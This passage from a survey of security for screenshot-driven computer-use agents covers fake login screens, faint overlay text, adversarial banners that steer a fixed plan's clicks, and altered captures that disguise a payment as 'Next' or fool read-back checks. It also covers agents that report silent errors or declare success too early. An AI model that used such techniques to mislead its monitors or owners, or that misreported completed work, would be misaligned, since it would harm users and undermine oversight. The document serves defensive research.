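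In a related test, *Repeat-After-Me* found that shrinking an image and enlarging it again reduced the success rate of its own attack to 4 percent on GPT-5.5, but only to 25 percent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 57 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker did not adapt the attack to this defence.

Hidden corners look easier to deal with than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They say there is no straightforward software solution and regard masking the corners as a workaround. But an agent can get the corner radius from Android, as the attacker does, and paint over the pixels outside the arc. On the Pixel 4, each corner hides (1 − π/4) × 132² ≈ 3,740 pixels, so all four make up 0.6 percent of the screenshot. The owner can't see these pixels, so the agent loses nothing it should rely on. Masking the camera cutout would also remove the September study's decoy from the screenshot, but not the faint text beside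 it.

The July paper reports no fixes by the five projects. Its researchers contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but those companies' programmes for reporting security flaws did not cover research projects with public code. The projects' own pages had no private channel for reports. The researchers instead used public contacts and outside reporting services, with a 90-day waiting period where feasible.

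### Protections in Android

Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) notes that Google had announced a defence against something similar in May. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), Android will warn owners about apps that use accessibility services to keep imperceptible content on the screen. Google's announcement does not mention the ordinary permission to draw over other apps, which the faint text in the July study relied on.

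In Android 17, an optional set of stricter protections will also deny accessibility services to apps that aren't labelled as accessibility tools. That should stop the fake login screen as the researchers built it, because their app used those services to detect when WeChat opened.

A more thorough solution is to stop using a developer tool to control the phone. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a system interface for assistant apps. The owner approves a session through a system dialog, and Android runs up to six chosen apps on a virtual device. The assistant captures the screen and sends taps within that session. This design would avoid shared storage, and an overlay on the phone's main display would probably not appear in the capture. Faint text that an app draws in its own window would still appear.

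Independent agents may not get such access. In proceedings before the European Commission, Google defended a system of "vetted partnerships" for apps with highly sensitive capabilities. An open-source project without such a partnership might have to keep using ADB.

### Why a confirmation prompt can fail

Many designs have the agent ask the owner before it does anything risky. Zhang and colleagues explain that this fails when the screenshot has been altered, because the model usually decides which actions are risky and bases that decision on the screenshot. If an altered screenshot labels a payment button "Next", the model has no reason to ask. If it asks anyway, its request will describe the action shown in the screenshot. The owner then agrees to open the next page, but the tap makes a payment.

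The same problem affects handing control back to the owner. Google's new interface lets an assistant hand over control for transaction confirmations, and the owner can also take over at any time. But an assistant that doesn't recognise a transaction won't hand over control. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says the company's assistant, Gemini, is designed to require confirmation before purchases, but doesn't explain how Gemini recognises a purchase. Google was still building further safeguards against prompt injection.

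Zhang and colleagues conclude that the need for confirmation must depend on what the action does, not on how the model interprets the screen. A tap consists only of coordinates, so information about its effect has to come from the app that receives it or from the system. A banking app, for example, can detect that a tap will send a payment and show the payee and amount itself. The confirmation must also require something the agent can't provide, such as a fingerprint, because the agent could tap an "OK" button itself.

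Android has had a suitable mechanism, Google's Protected Confirmation, since version 9 on phones with the right hardware. A protected part of the processor displays the prompt and records the owner's approval, and is designed to do so even if Android itself has been compromised. According to Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*, the signed record includes the text the owner saw, so a bank's server can compare that text with the payment it received. The mechanism is much like the separate devices that banks gave their customers, but it is built into the phone.

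A change to Android's source code, copied in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, marks the feature for retirement because it was expensive for phone makers to maintain and app developers had not adopted it. The notice is undated and a related change was later reversed, so the feature's current status is uncertain. According to the notice, the more common alternatives, such as keys that require the owner to unlock them, are less secure. A fingerprint can prove that the owner approved something, but not that they saw the correct payee and amount.

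## Late 2026: signed captures, fixed plans and checks of saved results

Google's Protected Confirmation signs the text that a phone's owner approved. Developers could similarly sign an agent's screenshots to show where each image came from. Other approaches depend less on the image. The agent can follow a plan written before anything on the screen could influence it, or a separate program can check the saved result after the agent has acted.

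### What a signed screenshot would prove

A signed screenshot could rely on attestation, which the AEGIS relay uses to show customers which program is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to prove that a chatbot's answer went through a particular safety filter. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, adds a random number that exposes old attestations. Applied to screenshots, the combined procedure would work like this:

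1. When the capture program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code, *m*.
2. The party that wants a screenshot sends a random number, *n*, that it has never used before.
3. The program takes a new screenshot, *x*, notes the time, *t*, and computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *n*, *t*).
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* together with a key that ordinary software cannot read.
5. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares *m* with the hash of the program it expects, and recomputes *d* from the image it received.

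If everything matches, the recipient knows which program produced the image and that nobody has changed it since. The signature must also be new, because nobody could have known *n* in advance. The program could still, in principle, sign an old image, but *m* identifies its exact code, so anyone who has that code can check that it takes a fresh screenshot for each request.

The time *t* comes from the machine's own clock. C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of photos and videos, allows a time-stamping service to add a second signature. For a screenshot, this would show that the image existed by a certain time, but not how long it had existed.

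Jin and colleagues tested their system by changing the filter's code in 10 trials, one byte of the attestation in 100, and the chatbot's answer in another 100. The verification caught every change. Producing an attestation took about 0.1 seconds and checking it took 0.005 seconds, which would add little to a step that already takes the model several seconds. Running the whole agent in protected hardware slowed its responses by 25 to 38 percent.

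### What the signature would leave open

A valid signature would not show that the screen's contents were trustworthy. A fake login window, a malicious image patch or a phone overlay with faint text would all appear in a correctly signed screenshot. C2PA's *Content Credentials* deliberately leaves out such judgements. Under its guiding principles, the specifications cover whether statements about a file belong to it, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, but not whether they are "good" or "bad". Jin and colleagues likewise warn against treating their proof as evidence of safety. One of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test.

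The signature also doesn't prove that the pixels were unaltered when the capture program received them. The program gets them from the operating system and its display software, and an attacker who controls either can make the program sign a false image. The hash *m* would therefore have to cover that software too, which is feasible on a virtual machine in the cloud, where the hardware can measure each component as the machine starts.

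Signing captures securely is harder on an ordinary desktop. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents' logins, notes that hardware can stop anyone from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process asked for a signature. Malware on the same computer might therefore submit its own picture and receive a valid signature.

Resizing an image changes its hash, so the capture program could shrink the image before signing it, or the runtime could keep the original and a signed record of the resizing. C2PA's format can hold a record of edits. Streaming the image directly to the PC, as the phone agent MobA does, avoids the vulnerable file but gives a later investigator no proof of what the agent received.

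### Systems that sign screenshots, code or logs

At least one project does sign agents' screenshots. Bernstein's *Browser / computer-use adapter (computer_use)*, the documentation of an open-source tool, describes how the software records each action of a browser or desktop agent. It first hashes the screenshot taken before the action together with a summary of the page's structure. It then combines this hash, *o*<sub>t</sub>, with the action and the previous entry:

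*c*<sub>t</sub> = Hash(*c*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>, action).

Bernstein signs every entry and stores the exact image. If someone later changes one byte of a stored screenshot, the recomputed hash no longer matches, and the software reports which action the screenshot belonged to. But Bernstein's software signs whatever bytes it receives, so if an attacker had already swapped two buttons, as in ScreenSwap, it would sign the swapped image and the records would be consistent.

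*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which proposes logging a hash of each screenshot, has the same limit and explicitly excludes a compromised runtime. It also notes that a log needs the original images as well as the hashes, because nobody can retake a screenshot once the screen has changed. A thousand text records take about half a megabyte, and a thousand screenshots hundreds of megabytes or more. In its tests, the full logging system detected 98.3 percent of 120 deliberately introduced faults. None of the six kinds of fault was an altered screenshot, so the figure doesn't apply to that attack.

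The systems with hardware support sign other things. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system built on protected processors and graphics chips. Omega attests an agent's code, models, inputs and results, and logs messages to tools and other agents. Sokolov's prototype binds the outcome of an action to the state of the machine. It detected a changed model measurement, a replayed attestation and a forged outcome. Because it ran on an emulated security chip, it demonstrates the procedure but not the protection that real hardware would give.

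The IETF draft standard *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) covers the tool's name, the decision and the time. No published system appears to combine hardware attestation with an agent's screen captures.

A signed log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that if a runtime never records a forbidden action, the signatures and hashes on its other entries remain valid. It cites an experiment in which researchers removed entries from an agent's log or added false ones 28 times. The runtime's own hash chain revealed none of these changes, while a log kept outside the runtime revealed all of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident logs, therefore guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that it receives every event.

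### Plans written before the agent sees the screen

Attestation is meant to make screenshots more trustworthy, whereas in January 2026 Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a way to limit what a misleading screenshot could make an agent do. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, divides the work between two models. A planner writes a complete program from the user's task and a list of available functions, without seeing the screen. The program then calls a separate vision-language model to find out, for example, where the search box is or whether a cookie banner is visible.

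An ordinary interpreter runs the program and uses the answers to fill in click coordinates and choose between branches. Text on a web page can't add a step, because the planner finished the program before the system looked at the page. An email telling the agent to send a password to a stranger has no effect if the program doesn't include that action.

The planner has to anticipate whatever the screen might show, so its programs are long. They averaged 213 lines, 41 function calls and 40 branches, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. Programs for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call named functions such as one for sending email, averaged 52 lines and 4 branches.

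The system also solved more tasks when the planner's instructions included advice on common situations, such as cookie banners, and a requirement to observe the screen, verify an expected condition and only then act. With this guidance, it solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts. A version without the guidance solved 11.

The next table shows results on OSWorld. The first three rows cover only tasks that the named model had already solved as an ordinary agent within 15 steps.

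| Vision-language model | Tasks | Solved at the first attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 it had solved | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) in five attempts |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 it had solved | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) in five attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 it had solved | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five attempts |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 that OSWorld can score | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three attempts |

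According to the study's summary, the design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. That figure is for Claude with five attempts, and a single attempt retained 28 percent. To benefit from five attempts, a user would have to know which one had worked, and the failed ones might already have changed files or sent messages.

The summary also reports an improvement of up to 19 percent for small models, but this compares three attempts with fixed plans to one attempt by the ordinary agent. With UI-TARS, the success rate rose from 24.4 to 29.0 percent, a relative gain of 19 percent. Both rates include 30 tasks that count as successes by default. With one attempt each, the fixed plans score slightly lower than the ordinary agent, at (51 + 30)/369 = 22.0 percent compared with (60 + 30)/369 = 24.4 percent.

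These results may understate what the design could do now, because the study's planners date from 2025 and newer ones would probably anticipate more. The planner seems to matter more than the model that processes the screen, since three quite different vision-language models solved 65 to 68 percent of the same 60 tasks in five attempts. Better planning won't help if the steps are on the screen, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a document.

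### Steering an approved plan

A fixed plan still depends on the vision-language model's output. Suppose the plan is to click "Accept" if a cookie banner is visible and otherwise continue to the search box. An attacker can't add a third option, but a false picture can make the program click "Accept" when it should continue to the search box. It can also lead to the wrong coordinates for a planned click. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering.

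The demonstration used an advertisement made to look like a cookie banner. Most plans for web tasks check for such banners early on, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the task. The vision-language model returned the position of the fake button, and the planned click took the agent to the attacker's website.

A second check, which compared the click with the page's DOM, stopped the attack in a simple banner because the DOM labelled that area as an advertisement. It failed when the attacker could supply the banner's HTML and replace the label with one for a cookie notice.

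The other attack changed the pixels of a banner on a medical website. When the program asked UI-TARS for the link to a database of natural products, the model returned the position of a link to a particular drug, along with an explanation that the drug was a natural product. Another model, which received the screenshot, the page's DOM and this explanation, accepted the click. The researchers needed access to UI-TARS's weights to create the banner, which they optimised for one page.

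Foerster and colleagues assumed that the agent's own software was intact, so they did not test altered captures. ScreenSwap would probably work at first. The plan would specify the "Acknowledge Alert" button, the vision-language model would find that label in the altered image, and the click would open the dialog for resetting credentials. The plan could still limit the damage, since it would have no step for confirming a reset. But a general routine for clearing unexpected dialogs might remove that protection by clicking "OK".

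A user can also read the plan before it runs, which isn't possible with an agent that decides as it goes. But few users would read 213 lines of code, and approving the plan means approving every branch, including those that would run only if a screenshot were false.

### False alarms add up

An alternative is to let the agent work normally and have a second model examine each step. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, argues that this stops too many runs in which nothing is wrong. Suppose the checker raises a false alarm on 5 percent of correct steps, independently each time. A correct run of 25 steps passes every check with probability 0.95<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.28. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

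1 − 0.95<sup>25</sup> ≈ 72 percent.

Most of those steps only open pages or menus. If two of them save or send something and the checker examines only those two, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup> ≈ 10 percent. According to Abrich, typical office workflows have 15 to 60 actions, of which one to three change saved data. Every error in the saved data must come from one of these actions, so skipping the others doesn't miss any of these errors, provided the software can tell which actions change saved data.

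The 72 percent figure assumes that any alarm ends the run. False alarms do less harm if they only cancel a click. When Su and colleagues ran Xu's check just before each click, it cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps. At that rate, about 59 percent of 25-step runs (1 − 0.965<sup>25</sup>) would have at least one cancellation, yet the agent completed as many tasks as it did without the check, presumably because it could try again.

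Abrich also tested the argument on 120 recorded desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5, of which 63 had succeeded and 57 had failed without warning. A checker that examined every step flagged all 120. When it examined only the steps that changed data and used a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, it flagged 11 of the successful runs and 15 of the failed ones, so it raised far fewer false alarms but missed nearly three quarters of the failures.

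### What a screenshot cannot show

Many of these failures may not have been visible in the screenshots. Suppose an agent saves a note in a patient's record and returns to the list of patients. If the list looks the same whether or not the note was saved, no model can tell from that screenshot whether it was. The transparent page element causes a similar problem because it also leaves the pixels unchanged.

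Abrich expresses this with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the part of the result that matters is off-screen, the screenshot contains no information about whether the result is right. The checker's decision is then independent of the truth:

P(accepts and result is wrong) = P(accepts) × P(result is wrong).

If 30 percent of results are wrong and the checker accepts 80 percent of runs, it accepts wrong results in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 percent of all runs. A stricter checker that accepts 40 percent reduces this to 12 percent, but it also accepts half as many correct results. In both cases, 30 percent of the accepted results are wrong.

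The proof assumes that the screenshot contains no trace of the result, so it can't show how often this happens. Abrich's further tests give some idea. He trained a checker to compare the first and last screenshots of each run and tested it on 160 runs in four programs it had not seen. It caught 52 percent of the failures and raised false alarms on 7 percent of the successful runs, which is much better than before. Abrich attributes the failures it missed to files, mail folders and settings that the screenshots did not show.

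*OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents, also treats hidden application state as a common problem, so it gives each application its own program for reading that state. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other checkers approved the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the device's media store. In another case, both checkers rejected a playlist that VeriCUA confirmed was correct by checking the player's database.

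Having a second model check the screen is less useful for this purpose. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has an independent model check fresh screenshots without access to the agent's reasoning. This guards against an agent that declares success too early, but the screenshots still don't show what is in an unopened folder.

### Reading back the saved result

Looking up the saved result after an action is called read-back. Abrich's system, CommitJIT, checks an action before it changes any data, for example by confirming that names and amounts match the documents the user supplied. After the action, it can verify the result in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

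1. It looks for the saved values, a confirmation or an error message on the next screen.
2. It reopens the record and reads the values.
3. It reads the record in a separate browser session that can't make changes.
4. It queries the database, the file system or the application's programming interface.

If the result doesn't match, the agent gets up to two chances to repair it before CommitJIT passes the case to a person. The final receipt records the weakest method used in the run. If CommitJIT could check only the pixels, it labels the result as pixel-only and does not certify it as verified.

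Abrich reports the rates of silent errors and verified completions, which the table gives in percent. A silent error is a run that the system accepts as complete although the result is wrong or breaks a rule. A verified completion is a correct run that the system accepts. The two rates need to be read together because a system that handed every case to a person would have no silent errors but also no verified completions.

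| Benchmark | Runs | Silent errors, agent alone | Silent errors, with CommitJIT | Verified completions, agent alone | Verified completions, with CommitJIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthAdminBench, 26 tasks with two models | 52 | 61.5 | 1.9 | 38.5 | 11.5 |
| HealthAdminBench, all tasks, no clinic rules supplied | 135 | 32.6 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| MedHarnessBench, clinical tasks | 12 | 91.7 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |
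| OS-Harm, agent misbehaviour | 20 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| ERPBench, business software | 16 | 31.3 | 0 | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The first row covers clinical administration tasks, such as working with patient records and insurers' websites. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted the same 26 tasks. On their own, the agents produced 32 silent errors and 20 correct results. With CommitJIT, they produced one silent error and six verified completions, and the system passed the other 45 runs to a person. Of those, 28 were wrong and 17 correct.

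CommitJIT thus removed nearly all silent errors, mainly by declining to approve most runs. It still chose better than chance, since six of the seven runs it accepted were correct, compared with about three expected from a random seven. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. A clinic might be willing to review 45 cases to avoid 31 undetected mistakes, but it would save little work.

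In the small ERPBench test, both rates improved, but the drop from five silent errors to none in 16 runs could be chance. On MedHarnessBench, CommitJIT accepted nothing. It could confirm that a note existed, but not that the medical judgement in it was right.

In 105 runs on compressed remote desktops, the software never saved to the wrong record, but it stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. Many of these false stops came from shifts of one or two pixels, a blinking text cursor or an image that was still sharpening.

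### A retracted result and a commercial interest

The second version of Abrich's paper, from December 2026, retracts one of the first version's results. Abrich had simulated a crash partway through a series of entries and reported that agents without CommitJIT then saved the same record twice in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another, while agents with CommitJIT never did.

The comparison was unfair because the agents without CommitJIT received the page's controls and links but not its text, so they often couldn't see that the record already existed. Abrich repeated the test on 32 tasks with the same page text and notes for every agent, and none of them created a duplicate. CommitJIT's remaining advantage was needing 100 model calls instead of 280. Several conditions had changed at once, so Abrich can't say which one eliminated the duplicates. A related result on interrupted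 sessions is still based on the old, limited view.

Abrich is the founder and chief executive of the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it. He discloses this and explains the retraction in detail, which makes the paper easier to assess. But he designed the software, chose its settings and ran the tests, and he revised one part after seeing results on the tasks used to evaluate it. An independent test would therefore be especially useful for checking the large reductions in silent errors.

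### When the attacker controls the read-back

Most of these tests concern accidental mistakes, such as a missed form or a value in the wrong field. Some include prompt injections or deceptive overlays, but none involves the kind of attacker in ScreenSwap, who alters captures. Against such an attacker, a read-back through the same capture route can fail completely.

An agent can check its work by reopening the record and looking at the saved data on screen. If an attacker alters the capture so that it always shows the screen the agent expects, the model sees the same picture whatever was actually saved, and the check provides no information about the result.

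In the ScreenSwap example, the attacker could paint a message that the alert had been acknowledged, and show the same false status when the agent reopened the alert. A new browser session wouldn't help if its screenshots also passed through the compromised runtime. Text isn't automatically safer, because if that runtime sends the database query and reports the answer, it can change the answer more easily than it can edit an image.

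The check therefore needs a separate way to read the saved data. A program on another machine could log in to the server with its own read-only account and find the alert still open. The guardrail Liu and colleagues propose needs its own capture of the display for the same reason.

What the separate program looks up also matters. A query about the alert would show that the task had failed, but not that someone had reset an administrator's credentials. *Task-State Governance* addresses this by checking both that the requested change has happened and that protected values have stayed the same. It uses screenshots, but the same comparison would work on server records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains why the second check is harder. One authentic record can prove that an agent broke a rule, but proving that it broke none requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

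The service that carries out the action can supply such a record. In the design of *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service signs a receipt for each request it receives, and the agent holds none of the signing keys. A compromised runtime could still make the agent send the wrong request, but it couldn't forge a receipt for the right one. If the agent reset a credential but its log listed an acknowledged alert, the owner would find a signed receipt for the reset. The service has to cooperate, and the receipts offer little protection if it runs on the same compromised computer.

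Even a trustworthy read-back comes after the action. It can lead to a quick correction if the agent saved a wrong address, but nobody can take back a message that someone has already read. For irreversible actions, the independent check has to come before the click takes effect.
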